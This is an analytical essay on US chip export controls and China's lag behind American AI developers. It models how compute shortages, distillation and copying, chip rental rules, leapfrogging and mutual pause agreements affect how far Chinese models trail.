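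| Source of compute | H100-equivalents | 90% range |
|---|---|---|
| Legal purchases from foreign companies | 460,000 | 395,000–570,000 |
| Smuggling | 452,000 | 193,500–1,345,000 |
| Chinese-made chips | 904,000 | 560,000–1,100,000 |
| Chips rented abroad | 1,026,000 | 600,000–1,800,000 |
| Total | about 2.8 million | 1.8–4.8 million |

The world total is about 20 million. If American companies could use everything that China doesn't, they would have about six times as much as China, or three to ten times across ChinaTalk's range. A second ChinaTalk estimate, inferred from what Chinese models need for training and use, was nearly the same 2.8 million.

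Other national estimates are close to this. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* reports that 72% of the AI compute sold since 2022 ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, a ratio of about seven. That count is based on where the chips are located, so it excludes compute rented abroad. Freedom Frequency's November 2026 essay *America and China* also puts the ratio at roughly seven, and *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?* (Parrack, 2026) puts it at about nine.

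But individual companies train the models, and the ratio of compute between two companies can be very different from the ratio between their countries. Epoch AI estimates that at the end of 2025 OpenAI used 1.7 million H100-equivalents, Google DeepMind 1.6 million, Anthropic 1.2 million, Meta's AI laboratory 1 million and Elon Musk's SpaceXAI 0.6 million. Together they used about 30% of the world total. Most of the rest goes to cloud customers, other companies and other uses of AI.

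The ratio of an American company's compute to a Chinese company's depends on which pair one chooses, because nobody has published comparable figures for the leading Chinese developers. OpenAI's R&D compute in 2024 cost 23 times as much as Z.ai's over roughly the following year, and 35 times as much as MiniMax's. But Z.ai and MiniMax are small start-ups, and Alibaba has far more money. AI Futures Project's *Why America Wins* puts OpenAI's share of the world's advanced compute at 5% to 10% and DeepSeek's at barely 1%, a ratio of five to ten. Parrack assumes that a leading American laboratory has about 3.5 times as much compute as its Chinese counterpart.

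So the shortage could be anything from about 3.5-fold to 35-fold. Ten is a reasonable middle value, and Epoch AI uses it too.

The Chinese compute shortage has also been smaller in practice than the export rules suggest. Moonshot's Kimi K3 was the model most often cited in 2026 as proof that China had caught up. Moonshot got the vast majority of its access to Nvidia chips through data centres outside China, and those chips played a vital role in training K3, according to Parekh (2026) in *AI*, a newsletter that summarises reporting by The Information. ChinaTalk had thought that Chinese companies probably couldn't use rented foreign chips for large-scale training.

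### From a shortage to a lag

A simple model gives the lag that a shortage should produce. It uses effective compute, which is physical compute multiplied by the efficiency of the training methods. Suppose the leader's effective compute grows by a factor of g each year. The follower always has 1/r as much as the leader. Learning from the leader cuts the compute the follower needs for a given capability by a factor of m, the copying gain. Then:

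1. The leader reaches some capability with an amount C of effective compute.
2. After t years the leader has C × g^t and the follower has C × g^t / r.
3. The follower needs only C / m, so it reaches the capability once g^t = r / m.

Solving for t gives

lag = ln(r / m) / ln(g) + d

where ln is the natural logarithm and d is the time the follower takes to notice what the leader has done and train a model of its own.

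Suppose a follower has a tenth of the leader's effective compute and neither copies the leader nor is delayed by anything else. It is then as capable as the leader was when the leader had a tenth of its current effective compute. If the leader's compute is growing fast, the leader was at that level recently, so the lag is short.

OpenAI's physical compute roughly quadrupled in 2024 and again in 2025, by Epoch AI's estimate. OpenAI has committed to spending about $50 billion on compute in 2026, roughly three times its 2025 budget. If a dollar buys 1.4 times as much computation each year, that would mean another quadrupling. By the standard estimate, training methods improve nearly threefold a year. Multiplying four by three gives g = 12.

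With r = 10 and no copying gain, the lag is ln(10) / ln(12) = 0.93 years, or about 11 months. With a copying gain of three, it is just under six months. Measured lags are therefore compatible with a tenfold shortage of compute, even if compute is the only constraint.

The value of g is uncertain, so the table shows the lag in months for a range of values, with r = 10 and d left out.

| Growth in effective compute (g) | Basis | m = 1 | m = 2 | m = 3 | m = 5 |
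|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | Growth in chip sales, standard rate for methods | 14.2 | 9.9 | 7.4 | 4.3 |
| 9 | Growth in world capacity, standard rate for methods | 12.6 | 8.8 | 6.6 | 3.8 |
| 12 | OpenAI's growth, standard rate for methods | 11.1 | 7.8 | 5.8 | 3.3 |
| 24 | OpenAI's growth, methods improving 6× | 8.7 | 6.1 | 4.5 | 2.6 |
| 40 | OpenAI's growth, methods improving 10× | 7.5 | 5.2 | 3.9 | 2.3 |

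The row with the slowest growth uses about 2.5-fold a year, the rate at which Epoch AI found that the computing power of chips sold each quarter has grown since 2024. The next row uses 3.3-fold a year, which Emberson reports in *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months* as the growth in total capacity since 2022. The leading developers have grown faster than either rate by taking a rising share of the world's chips. Epoch AI points out in *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* that this can't continue for long, because once they hold a large share they can grow only about as fast as chip production. If their growth slows, the same shortage will produce a longer lag.

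The lag grows with the logarithm of the shortage, so even a large change in the shortage has a modest effect. With g = 12, doubling the shortage from tenfold to twentyfold adds only 3.3 months. A follower with a hundredfold shortage would be 22 months behind if it copied nothing. Anyone who expects a tenfold shortage to put a follower many years behind is implicitly assuming that the frontier moves slowly.

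### What the model leaves out

The model assumes that capability depends on effective compute, which is the claim in dispute. It can therefore show only that a short lag is consistent with compute being important.

It also assumes that the follower's methods are as good as the leader's and improve as fast. That is doubtful if research needs compute. Parrack estimates that a lab with 3.5 times as much compute might do research about 1.9 times as fast. If the leader's methods improve threefold a year, the follower's research runs at 1/1.9 the speed of the leader's, and no knowledge passes between them, the follower's methods would improve only about 1.8-fold a year. The gap in effective compute would widen, and the lag would grow by about two and a half months each year.

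Epoch AI's figures for 2023 to 2025 show no such steady growth. Either a lot of knowledge did reach the followers, or research depends less on compute than Parrack assumes.

Using the same copying gain, m, for every skill is another simplification. Distillation saves far more compute on competition mathematics than on questions that require wide knowledge, so m and the lag should differ from one skill to another. Copying can't help with a capability that nobody has shown yet, so m is 1 in that case. If m is larger than r, the formula gives a negative lag, which would mean that the follower arrives first. In reality, the lag can't fall below d for a capability that the follower learns from the leader.

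The delay d offsets much of the time that copying saves. Epoch AI suggests three months for a new training run. With r = 10, m = 3 and g = 12, that brings the lag to nearly nine months. A follower working independently wouldn't have to wait for the leader's release, so its lag would be 11 months with no added delay. Copying would therefore save only about two months, even though it cuts the compute required by two-thirds. The delay is shorter for followers that were already working on the same idea, as DeepMind was before GPT-3.

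### The same lag from different causes

The formula relates four unknowns to one measured number, so several different explanations fit the data equally well. Statisticians call this an identification problem. The table shows the copying gain that would produce a lag of exactly six months for some of the estimates of r given above, with g = 12 and no delay.

| Shortage (r) | Where the figure comes from | Copying gain needed (m) |
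|---|---|---|
| 3.5 | Parrack's pair of leading laboratories | 1 |
| 7 | The two countries | 2 |
| 10 | Epoch AI's round number | 2.9 |
| 35 | OpenAI and MiniMax, R&D spending | 10 |

If Parrack's ratio is right, copying isn't needed to explain a six-month lag. But if a Chinese company had only a 35th of its rival's compute and trailed by six months, it would have to be saving 90% of the compute by learning from the rival. The other two unknowns also affect the copying gain needed. For a tenfold compute shortage, a three-month delay raises it from 2.9 to 5.4, and g = 40 lowers it to 1.6.

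The same six-month lag could also occur if extra compute were useless. Every serious developer might already have more chips than it can use well, while Chinese engineers still need six months to work out and reproduce what American engineers have done. So the length of the lag alone can't show that Chinese developers have enough compute, or that compute decides who leads.

Changes in the Chinese compute shortage and the lag would be more informative than their levels. Halving the shortage should shorten the lag by about three months if compute matters as it does in the model, and should not shorten it at all if extra compute is useless. But there has been little change to learn from in the past few years. Epoch AI weakly guesses that the overall gap in compute has stayed about the same and that this is why the gap in capability has too. The model also predicts a constant lag when r, m and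 g are constant, but so does the theory that compute is irrelevant.

Epoch AI finds that the gap in compute per training run has widened somewhat. This is hard to interpret because the models with the most training compute weren't always the best. Grok 3 and Grok 4, for example, were probably inefficient for their size. Reasoning models also arrived in the middle of the period and changed how much capability a given amount of compute could produce.

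### What would count against each side

Defenders of the controls could use the fast-follower argument to explain almost any lag, by attributing a short one to Chinese developers copying and a growing one to the chip shortage starting to take effect. The argument is useful as a prediction only if some outcome would show it to be wrong.

If compute is the constraint, Chinese developers should not regularly be the first to show important new capabilities. A single case wouldn't be enough to refute that claim. Suppose that each new capability is equally likely to come from any unit of compute in the world, and that China has an eighth of it. China would then be first about one time in eight. It would have a 26% chance of being first in none of ten cases, so an unbroken American record over ten capabilities would only weakly support the claim. But China would have less than a 1% chance of being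 first in five or more of the ten, so that result would be strong evidence that something other than compute decides who leads.

A new method or a top score doesn't necessarily count as a new capability. The latent attention and GRPO techniques that DeepSeek published were original, but neither was a capability that earlier models lacked. Kimi K3 ranked first in July 2026, ahead of Claude Fable 5, on a test where people compare web pages built by models, but American models had been building web pages for years.

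The defenders' argument would also be wrong if the lag stayed the same once copying stopped. With r = 10, m = 3 and g = 12, losing the whole copying gain should lengthen the lag from just under six months to about 11. If copying had involved a three-month delay, the lag should lengthen by about two months.

Something close to this test began in September 2026, when, according to Parekh, Anthropic and OpenAI started policing distillation far more aggressively. In internal discussions in October, DeepSeek researchers estimated that if distillation became impossible, the gap between the best American and Chinese models could grow to nine months, up from about three to six.

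By the lag formula with g = 12, the extra three to six months mean that distillation cuts the compute a Chinese developer needs by a factor of 1.9 to 3.5, a range that includes the threefold copying gain in the worked example. A nine-month lag with a tenfold shortage would leave a copying gain of about 1.6 from papers, downloadable models and everything else. The DeepSeek estimate is only a forecast, and it reached the public third-hand. But DeepSeek's researchers know better than most people what they get from American models, and they evidently think they would be further behind without those models.

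The test is flawed because m is falling and r is rising at nearly the same time. In November the US government also restricted the renting of advanced chips in four South-East Asian countries and Brazil, and Moonshot has already scrapped a planned $150 million deal for Blackwell chips in Indonesia. If the lag grows in 2027, critics of the controls can attribute it to the loss of distillation, and defenders can attribute it to the loss of chips.

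Comparing companies might separate the two causes. The new rule should mainly hurt developers that trained mostly on rented foreign chips and used few outputs from American models, while the policing should mainly hurt those that had their own chips in China and trained heavily on Claude's answers. If the chip restrictions matter, the first group should lose ground to Chinese rivals that kept their chips. To make this comparison, outsiders would need to know much more than they do now about where each company trains its models and on what data.

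Results will also take time to appear. Models that Chinese companies release in early 2027 may still rely on text the companies collected before September and training runs they began before November.

If the lag stayed at three to six months through 2027 with access to both chips and distillation largely closed, that would count against the defenders more than any other result. It would suggest that Chinese developers needed both less than either side had thought. The result most damaging to the critics would be a lag that grew by several months at companies that lost chips but could still distil. Critics would also struggle to explain why Chinese developers spent so much renting Blackwell chips if more compute adds little.

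### Can a follower overcome a tenfold shortage?

Epoch AI considers three ways a developer with a tenth of the leader's compute might catch up: inventing better methods faster than the leader, reproducing the leader's methods, and using the leader's models. It expects developers with more compute to be at least as good at inventing methods. It thinks the spillover of methods between developers is too small to make much difference, and that it goes both ways. Distillation, which uses the leader's models, probably narrows the gap by a factor of several. Epoch AI concludes that the three together probably can't make up for a tenfold shortage of compute, but it stresses that its evidence is limited, and it doesn't rule out a breakthrough on the scale of reasoning models.

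This verdict is about catching up completely, which in the model would require a copying gain as large as the shortage. It is consistent with a short lag. If distillation cuts a tenfold gap to a threefold one, the follower is still about five and a half months behind when g is 12.

One good reply from critics is that scarcity makes developers more inventive. *Faced with less compute and fewer tokens, Chinese AI labs are tightening* (Osmonbekov, Fortune, 2026) reports that Chinese laboratories are narrowing the gap by being more efficient, and that analysts don't accept training on American models as the only explanation. The Cipher Brief describes Chinese companies as rapidly "decoupling" progress in AI from the number of chips. According to Epoch AI, this might happen because a developer whose training runs cost many times more also loses many times more when a risky idea fails, so the richest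 companies may keep to methods they trust.

The record so far gives this reply little support. The transformer, the scaling laws and reasoning models all came from Google or OpenAI, which had plenty of compute. Some improvements, including the transformer, also save more compute in larger runs, so the richest developers gain most from them. Martijn Rasser told The Cipher Brief that efficiency and compute "aren't substitutes at the frontier" because a developer there needs both.

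Kimi K3 is the best single piece of evidence for the critics. It led at web design and matched Fable 5 at writing kernels, the small programs that make AI chips run efficiently. scaling01 found that Chinese developers' scores on Artificial Analysis's index had been rising faster than American ones since the autumn of 2025. If those trends continued, Chinese models would overtake American ones on that index in late 2027.

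But on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which covers more kinds of work, the trend lines never cross. K3 was also weaker than the seven-month-old GPT-5.2 Pro on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems. And K3 isn't clearly an example of getting better results with fewer resources. It has 2.8 trillion parameters, while scaling01 takes a remark by Cursor's chief executive to suggest that Claude Opus 4.8, which K3 beat on many tests, has about 1.5 trillion.

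scaling01 offers several explanations for the faster Chinese progress. Following is easier than leading, the index covers public and easily practised skills, and distillation may have helped. The calculation also picked out the two fastest-improving Chinese companies, so luck may have played a part.

A stronger argument against the controls, made in CSIS's *Securing the AGI Laurel*, is that national totals are the wrong measure, because China needs only enough compute in one place for one laboratory to match the Americans. By the estimates above, China's 2.8 million H100-equivalents are more than the 1.7 million that OpenAI used at the end of 2025. If China could give one developer most of its chips, that developer would have no shortage compared with any single American company. *Why America Wins* makes the same point about a fivefold American advantage in national compute, and attributes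 the short lag of three to six months partly to both countries dividing their chips among many companies.

CSIS thinks China can already match training clusters of 100,000 chips and could perhaps keep up as American clusters grow to 300,000 or 500,000. It expects keeping up to become much harder by 2030, when training one frontier model may take millions of chips.

Pooling would be difficult because more than a third of ChinaTalk's total is in other countries, and the rest includes many incompatible types of chip that belong to competing companies. The largest Chinese sites are also still small. In *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap*, Cottier and Bye (2026) report that Huawei's data centre at Horinger in Inner Mongolia, one of the biggest in China, has about 7% of the capacity of SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. They expect Horinger to remain far behind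 until at least 2028.

If China managed to build a successful pooled project, that would show that the controls had left it with enough compute, not that compute is unimportant. Critics who argue that China could succeed by pooling its chips therefore can't also claim that extra compute adds little, since the purpose of pooling is to give one developer more chips.

### Enough compute for what?

Much of the disagreement comes from not specifying what the compute is for. A follower needs enough for one good final run and the exploration it can't skip. At 30% utilisation, 100,000 H100s can perform 10²⁶ operations in about 39 days, which is 25 times Epoch AI's estimate for R1. Those chips would be less than 4% of China's total. RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025) compares this with a manufacturer that has few production lines, which can still make one excellent product but not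 many kinds or very many units. RAND predicted in the spring of 2025 that China would probably match American models that year and did not regard this as a failure of the controls.

Leading takes more compute than following, because a leader also has to run the searches that fail. In the earlier example with 20 possible approaches, a developer that can test all of them at once finds the one that works in one round, while a developer that can test only two at a time may need ten. Parrack's estimate that 3.5 times the compute gives 1.9 times the speed implies that research speed rises roughly with the square root of compute, so a tenfold advantage in compute would make research a little over three times as fast. That would be a large advantage in finding new capabilities first, but it would hardly show in the lag, which measures how soon the other side copies them.

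Serving users takes the most compute in the long run, and copying a method doesn't reduce the amount needed. RAND describes AI systems as virtual employees and argues that a country with ten times the compute can employ about ten times as many. Parrack calculates that if the United States had nine times China's compute, China put half of its own into research, and the United States matched that amount, the United States would have about 17 times as much left as China for everything else.

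These ratios probably overstate the difference in capacity to serve users. H100-equivalents measure arithmetic speed, which matters most in training, while generating text depends heavily on how quickly a chip can read its memory. Nvidia designed the H20 for China with slow arithmetic and fast memory. ChinaTalk counts the 1.5 million H20s Chinese customers bought as 224,000 H100-equivalents, but considers each one arguably better than an H100 at serving users.

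Still, Chinese developers seem short of compute for this purpose. Moonshot had to turn away new subscribers within days of unveiling K3, when its scores were closest to the American leaders'. China's six leading AI firms together earn about a tenth as much from AI as OpenAI and Anthropic do, according to Epoch AI, though low prices and free downloads explain some of the difference.

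## Can denying compute keep a rival permanently one step behind?

The lag formula assumes that the follower always has the same fraction of the leader's compute and always saves the same fraction by copying, so it isn't suited to testing whether a follower could ever catch up. Defenders of the chip controls say that China will remain a follower as long as it is short of chips. Testing that claim requires a model in which the follower's position can change.

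### A gap that settles

Suppose the leader's capability rises by v units a month. The follower gains u units a month from its own research. It also learns from the leader, which closes a fraction δ of the gap each month. If the gap is G units, then

change in the gap each month = v − u − δG

When the gap is wide, the follower has a lot to copy and gains on the leader. When it is narrow, little is left to copy and the leader pulls away. The gap settles where the change is zero:

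steady gap = (v − u) / δ

With v = 1, u = 0.4 and δ = 0.1, the steady gap is six units, or six months of the leader's progress. At that distance the follower gains 0.4 units a month from research and 0.6 from copying, which matches the leader's pace of one unit a month.

The value of 0.4 is based on China having roughly a sixth as much compute as America, by ChinaTalk's count. If research speed rises with the square root of compute, as Parrack's estimate implied, a follower with a sixth of the leader's compute does research about 0.4 times as fast. The value of δ is much harder to estimate, and 0.1 is just a figure that gives a realistic lag.

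In this model, a follower can't catch up by copying alone. Faster copying narrows the gap but doesn't close it as long as u is smaller than v, and the follower eventually overtakes the leader if u is larger. Epoch AI reaches the same conclusion without equations. It considers three ways for a developer with little compute to keep up, and only inventing better methods offers a chance of overtaking.

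| Case | v | u | δ | Steady gap, in months of the leader's progress |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting values | 1 | 0.4 | 0.1 | 6 |
| Follower loses half its compute | 1 | 0.28 | 0.1 | 7.2 |
| Follower does no research of its own | 1 | 0 | 0.1 | 10 |
| Follower copies half as fast | 1 | 0.4 | 0.05 | 12 |
| Leader moves twice as fast | 2 | 0.4 | 0.1 | 8 |
| Follower's research is as fast as the leader's | 1 | 1 | 0.1 | 0 |

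Halving the follower's compute adds only about a month to the gap, while halving δ doubles it. But the second row assumes that copying needs no compute, and a follower needs compute for training runs to use what it learns. If halving its compute slowed its copying as much as its research, the steady gap would be about ten months.

The gap also takes time to adjust. With δ = 0.1, it moves halfway to its new level in about seven months. If a rule cut Chinese developers' compute at the end of 2026, about half of its effect on the gap would still be to come in the summer of 2027.

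*Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) uses a version of this model to study agreements between rival powers to pause AI development. In Gan's version both sides speed up over time, because their compute grows and better models help with research. Gan inferred how fast knowledge spreads from two judgements by the AI Futures Project, rather than measuring it. The judgements are that the follower is six months behind and that it would need 12 months to catch a leader that stopped. With the values that fit both, the follower closes 10.6% of the gap each month and gets 81% of its initial progress from copying.

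That share may be too high. It implies that the follower's own research is only as productive as it would be with 1.7% of the leader's compute, a nearly 60-fold shortage. Even between OpenAI and the small start-up MiniMax, the ratio was 35. Either Chinese developers get much less out of their chips than American developers, or they would need less than 12 months to catch a leader that stopped.

### Why old capabilities spread while new ones appear at the top

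*Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) explains the same pattern through falling costs. Better chips and better training methods both increase what a dollar of compute achieves. More developers can then reach any given level of performance, because it needs less investment (the access effect). Any given investment also buys more performance, which benefits the largest investors too (the performance effect).

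Suppose a capability needs $100 million of compute at first. The leader spends $100 million on a training run, a second company $10 million and a university group $1 million, and none of them ever changes its budget.

| | At first | After a tenfold gain in efficiency | After a hundredfold gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost of the capability | $100 million | $10 million | $1 million |
| Who can afford it | The leader | The leader and the second company | All three |
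| What the leader's run would have cost at first | $100 million | $1 billion | $10 billion |

If chips improve 1.4-fold a year and methods 2.8-fold, together they give a tenfold gain about every 20 months. The second company therefore gets the capability after 20 months. Nothing anyone does about chips changes that unless it cuts the company's budget. By then, the leader is training models that nobody could have afforded before.

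Pilz and colleagues got this result by assuming that developers keep their spending constant, that all of them benefit equally from better efficiency, and that nobody can use a model someone else trained. They relaxed each assumption later in the paper. In fact, the largest developers have raised their spending fastest and keep many improvements private, which widens the gap. Downloadable models narrow it because they give a capability to people who could not have paid for the training.

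### Reasons to expect the gap to last or grow

American developers are building much larger clusters. Epoch AI expected in April 2026 that leading companies would soon have data centres costing tens of billions of dollars each, with millions of chips. It thought the gap in capability was unlikely to narrow much over the following two or three years. It also quoted Tang Jie, the head of Z.ai, who suspected the gap was widening.

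A second reason is that AI now helps to develop AI. 祁, a Chinese AI entrepreneur, argues that this could turn the steady lag of recent years into a lasting difference in how fast American and Chinese developers improve. In the past, a stronger American model also helped Chinese developers, because it made a better teacher for distillation. Now American companies are trying to block distillation while using their best models in their own research, so less knowledge reaches their rivals and their lead helps them improve faster. 祁 says there isn't yet enough evidence that a lasting difference has emerged.

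METR estimated that Anthropic's models have been improving about 1.9 times as fast since October 2025. In the steady-gap model, if the leader's speed rises to 1.9 and the follower's research stays at 0.4, the gap grows from 6 units to 15, which is only about eight months of progress at the leader's new speed. If copying also becomes half as effective, the gap grows to 30 units, or nearly 16 months.

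But Chinese developers also use AI agents in their research. If both sides' research speeds up 1.9-fold, the lag stays at six months, but the capability gap still nearly doubles, to 11.4 units.

The model probably understates how far behind the follower could fall if the leader became very fast. It assumes that the follower closes a tenth of the gap each month, however wide it is, so the lag can never exceed ten months. Cohen and Levinthal's work on absorptive capacity suggests that this fraction, δ, would fall once the gap became too wide for the follower to understand what the leader is doing.

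Leaders can also keep their strongest AI systems to themselves. A follower can copy only what it can see, so in the model it settles six months behind the leader's released systems. If the leader delays releases, the delay adds to the follower's total lag. But the leader also gives up sales during that time, which could help pay for its next system.

The newest chip export rule targets compute that Chinese companies rent abroad. It took effect on 19 November 2026, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's summary, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). Exporters now need a licence to supply advanced chips if they know that a data centre will use them to provide "significant" compute to companies with headquarters in China. The threshold is 12 million units of total processing performance, a measure of chip speed, which is about 760 Nvidia H100s at about 15,800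 units each. At 30% utilisation, that many chips would need almost seven months to match the compute behind DeepSeek's R1, released in January 2025.

A company can't avoid the threshold by spreading its work over several sites, because data centres that share resources through a network count as one. Data centres that already served Chinese companies above the threshold have until mid-February 2027 to get a licence, but Morrison Foerster calls some of the legal claims in the rule about these existing arrangements contestable.

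Rented chips make up 36% of ChinaTalk's estimate of Chinese compute. If Chinese companies lost all of them and replaced none, the follower's research speed would drop from 0.4 to 0.32, and the steady gap would grow by less than a month. The lag formula, in which compute also limits copying, gives an increase of a little over two months.

### Reasons to expect the gap to close

China could make up the shortage with its own chips. In the steady-gap model, the gap disappears when Chinese research is as fast as American research, which requires Chinese compute to rise sixfold relative to American compute. A twofold relative rise would shorten the lag from six months to 4.3. American compute is growing several-fold a year, so Chinese supply has to grow even faster to gain any ground. Epoch AI thinks China is more likely to catch up in chipmaking over longer periods. Hampton (2025) notes in *Can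 China Build Advanced AI Without Advanced Chips?* that critics of the controls also argue that they encourage Beijing to build supply chains without Western parts. If so, controls that widen the gap now would also help China close it later.

Smuggling and foreign data centres have weakened the controls too. ChinaTalk estimates that together they supply just over half of China's compute. American officials suspect Megaspeed, a Singapore company that provides computing power to Chinese firms, of diverting Nvidia chips to China. According to Johnson, Megaspeed reportedly made $12 billion in deals with Nvidia. The Commerce Department began investigating the company in 2024, but the Treasury Secretary complained in November 2026 that Commerce had been slow to restrict Nvidia's sales to it. ABC News reported that President Trump suggested the Commerce Secretary may have delayed to avoid a "blow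 up" with China.

Changing political decisions make it hard to keep any chip shortage permanent. In January 2025 the Biden administration issued a worldwide licensing system for AI chips. The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it wouldn't enforce the system, which left companies unsure which older rules still applied. In 2026 the administration relaxed its policy on the H200 chip, then tightened the rules on foreign data centres. Chinese companies' foreign subsidiaries had needed licences since 2023, according to Quartz (2026), but those in countries such as Malaysia may have obtained advanced chips anyway.

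The gap could also close because the leader runs out of room to improve. Pilz and colleagues give the example of programs that read handwritten digits, which have been more than 99% accurate since the early 2000s. Extra compute adds almost nothing, so anyone can match the best. The task can also limit how much improvement is useful. A voice assistant that responds to a fixed list of commands doesn't get more useful when it learns to recognise rare words. Even without these limits, the leader's advantage shrinks if each further gain takes far more compute than the last.

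A follower is more likely to close the gap in particular uses, where there is a ceiling on how much performance is useful, than in AI as a whole. A model doesn't need to be the best in the world to answer customers' questions about their bookings, which is partly why Airbnb can rely on Qwen. No such ceiling is in sight for research mathematics or finding software flaws, where better models keep doing things older ones couldn't.

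### If the leader slows down

A leader might slow down or stop because it considers its next models too dangerous. If it stops, the follower draws level after

(1/δ) × ln(1 + δG/u) months

With the starting values, that is 10 × ln(2.5), or about nine months. Catching up takes longer than the six-month lag because the follower has less to copy as it gets closer. It starts at the leader's old speed and slows to 0.4 of that speed by the time it draws level.

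A leader that slows down keeps its lead only if it still advances at least as fast as the follower does through its own research. If the leader moves at 0.6 times its normal speed, the gap shrinks towards two units but never closes. At 0.3 times, the follower passes it after about 19 months. Gan calculates that a leader that normally uses half its compute to make models more capable could cut that share to 0.86% and stay ahead. That figure depends on Gan's very low estimate of the speed of the follower's own research. If the follower's research is 0.4 times as fast as the leader's, the same formula gives 8%.

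A follower's shortage of compute helps the leader most when the leader stops advancing. In Gan's model, a follower that is six months behind and relies heavily on copying then needs 12 months to catch up. A follower that is equally far behind but has as much compute as the leader needs only 4.4 months, because it never depended on the leader for its progress. Measuring how far behind the followers are therefore doesn't show which would catch up sooner.

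The timing of a slowdown also matters. Gan simulated a rule that slows the leader whenever the estimated monthly risk of a catastrophe gets too high. The rule mostly takes effect late, when models are most capable, which lets a less careful follower catch up. In the simulation, this raises the total probability of catastrophe from 80% to 97%. Spreading the delay evenly over the whole period works much better.

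Both countries could also agree to stop. The AI Futures Project has proposed that the United States and China pause between 2035 and 2040, with inspectors counting chips and auditing data centres. Gan's main result is that such an agreement gets harder to maintain the longer it lasts:

1. Both countries stop improving their models, but keep adding computing power.
2. A follower that secretly resumed work at the start of the pause would need 12 months to catch the leader. After one year of the pause it would need 8.6 months, and after two years 5.7.
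3. The other country therefore has less and less time to discover the violation and restart its own programme.
4. Inspections have to become more intensive to make up for this, and eventually they cost more than the agreement is worth to the countries.

To find the date when this happens, Gan assigns each country a payoff of 2.5 for a pause that both observe, 3.2 for cheating successfully and 1 for an open race. With these payoffs, cheating stops being attractive once the chance of being caught in time reaches 32%. With Gan's assumed cost of inspections, the agreement holds for almost 19 months. It holds for nearly 32 months if inspections cost half as much, and for only 11 if compute doubles every three months instead of every six. The payoffs and costs are invented, so the dates are only illustrations. But the time would shrink for the same reason under any pause that let chips accumulate,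 so such an agreement would naturally include a limit on new chips.

### Leapfrogging

A follower can also take the lead by finding a better method. In 1993 the economists Elise Brezis, Paul Krugman and Daniel Tsiddon published a theory of how this happens between countries, as when Britain overtook the Netherlands in the 18th century. In their account, the leading country has long experience with the existing technology and pays high wages because of it. A new technology is at first less productive than the old one is in experienced hands, so the leader has no reason to switch. A lagging country has less experience with the old technology and lower wages, so it adopts the new one, improves with practice and eventually overtakes the leader.

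A made-up example shows why the two respond differently. Suppose an experienced leader gets ten units of output from a given budget with the old method, while the follower gets five. A new method gives anyone six units from the same budget at first and 20 after years of practice. Switching would at first lower the leader's output by four units but raise the follower's by one.

The theory applies only if four conditions hold. The new method must look worse at first to people skilled in the old one, but eventually become much better. Experience with the old method must be of little use with the new one. The leader's costs must also be well above the follower's.

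Leading AI developers meet these conditions only in part. They have some reason to stay with methods they trust, because they lose more when a run fails. But they can try a new method on small models without giving up the old one, and they already spend most of their R&D compute on experiments. Their experience has also carried over to new methods so far. Reasoning models, the largest change of recent years, start from the same kind of base model as before, so developers who were good at training base models had an advantage.

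A leader can also copy the follower's discovery. Suppose a breakthrough takes the follower from six units behind to six units ahead at once, without changing how fast either side does research. The old leader still gains 0.6 units a month on its rival through research alone. It catches up in about seven months if it copies at the same rate as the follower did, and in ten if it copies nothing. To stay ahead, the follower would need a method that the old leader couldn't copy, or one that permanently made the follower's research faster.

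Hampton thinks a Chinese breakthrough that puts China on a faster path is possible but unlikely, partly because testing new methods takes compute. He cites a Chinese laboratory that was developing techniques similar to those behind OpenAI's video generator Sora, but could apply them only to clips a few seconds long. In 2024 the pseudonymous essayist Gwern made a more sweeping case, for the sake of argument, that the chip embargo hurts Chinese AI but lifting it would change little overall.

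Video generation has since become one of China's strengths. 祁 ranks Seedance, a family of models from TikTok's owner ByteDance, among the best in the world. He thinks this is partly because ByteDance can learn from its huge video platforms what viewers like and how people edit, although nothing public shows that it trained Seedance on users' videos. He also expects China's factories to provide useful data for robotics. A country that is behind in language models can still lead in other areas, particularly where progress depends on data its rival lacks.

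### What is one step worth?

A follower that stays six months behind still gets every capability the leader gets, so whether the controls succeed depends on their aim. The aim can be relative, to keep China behind the United States, or absolute, to prevent China from having certain capabilities or at least delay them. Hampton points out that better training methods are a much bigger problem for the absolute aim.

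American statements support both readings. ABC News describes the ban on selling the best chips as an attempt to keep an edge over China, which is a relative aim. The November rule, which Johnson quotes, is closer to an absolute aim. It says the restrictions will undermine Chinese companies' ability to use American chips "to train advanced SI models", where SI stands for super intelligence.

A policy can help with one aim and harm the other. Suppose a dangerous capability lies 24 units above the leader's current level and the follower starts 6 units behind.

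| Case | Leader reaches the capability | Follower reaches it | Follower's lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing changes | Month 24 | Month 30 | 6 months |
| Follower loses half its compute | Month 24 | Month 31 | 7 months |
| The same, and its copying slows too | Month 24 | Month 34 | 10 months |
| Leader moves twice as fast | Month 12 | Month 19 | 7 months |
| Leader stops for good after 12 months | Never | Month 51 | The follower is first |

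If the leader doubles its speed, its lead grows by a month, but the follower gets the capability 11 months sooner because it has more to copy. If the leader stops halfway, the follower gets the capability almost two years later, but before the leader does. Denying the follower compute is the only change in the table that both extends the lead and delays the follower, and it gains between one and four months. The last row assumes that the follower's research never speeds up and that there is no third developer, so the real delay would probably be shorter.

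The absolute aim is hard to achieve. The 2023 executive order on AI, since revoked, required developers to report any training run of more than 10²⁶ operations, and Hampton uses this threshold as a rough marker for dangerous capabilities. If methods improve threefold a year, a developer limited to a tenth of that compute can match such a run after about two years. China already has enough chips to do a run of that size without waiting for better methods.

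A delay is still useful if it gives people time to prepare defences. Pilz and colleagues suggest that leaders could use their better models for this, for example to find and repair software flaws before weaker models can exploit them. Open-weight models are four to seven months behind at hacking by the British and American measurements, so software companies have roughly that long to make repairs. Defence may be harder in biology, because even an excellent model might not find a cure for a toxic agent that someone designed with a slightly worse one.

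A small lead can also be decisive in direct competition. Pilz and colleagues mention stock trading, where the faster program takes the whole profit. By that logic, a six-month lead could matter a great deal in a war fought with AI systems, but only if the leader had deployed its newer models in time.

The largest benefit claimed for a short lead is that the leader could reach extremely capable AI first and then protect everyone from the follower's version. Gan's simulations show how much depends on this by giving the probability of a catastrophe under two assumptions about what happens once one country finishes.

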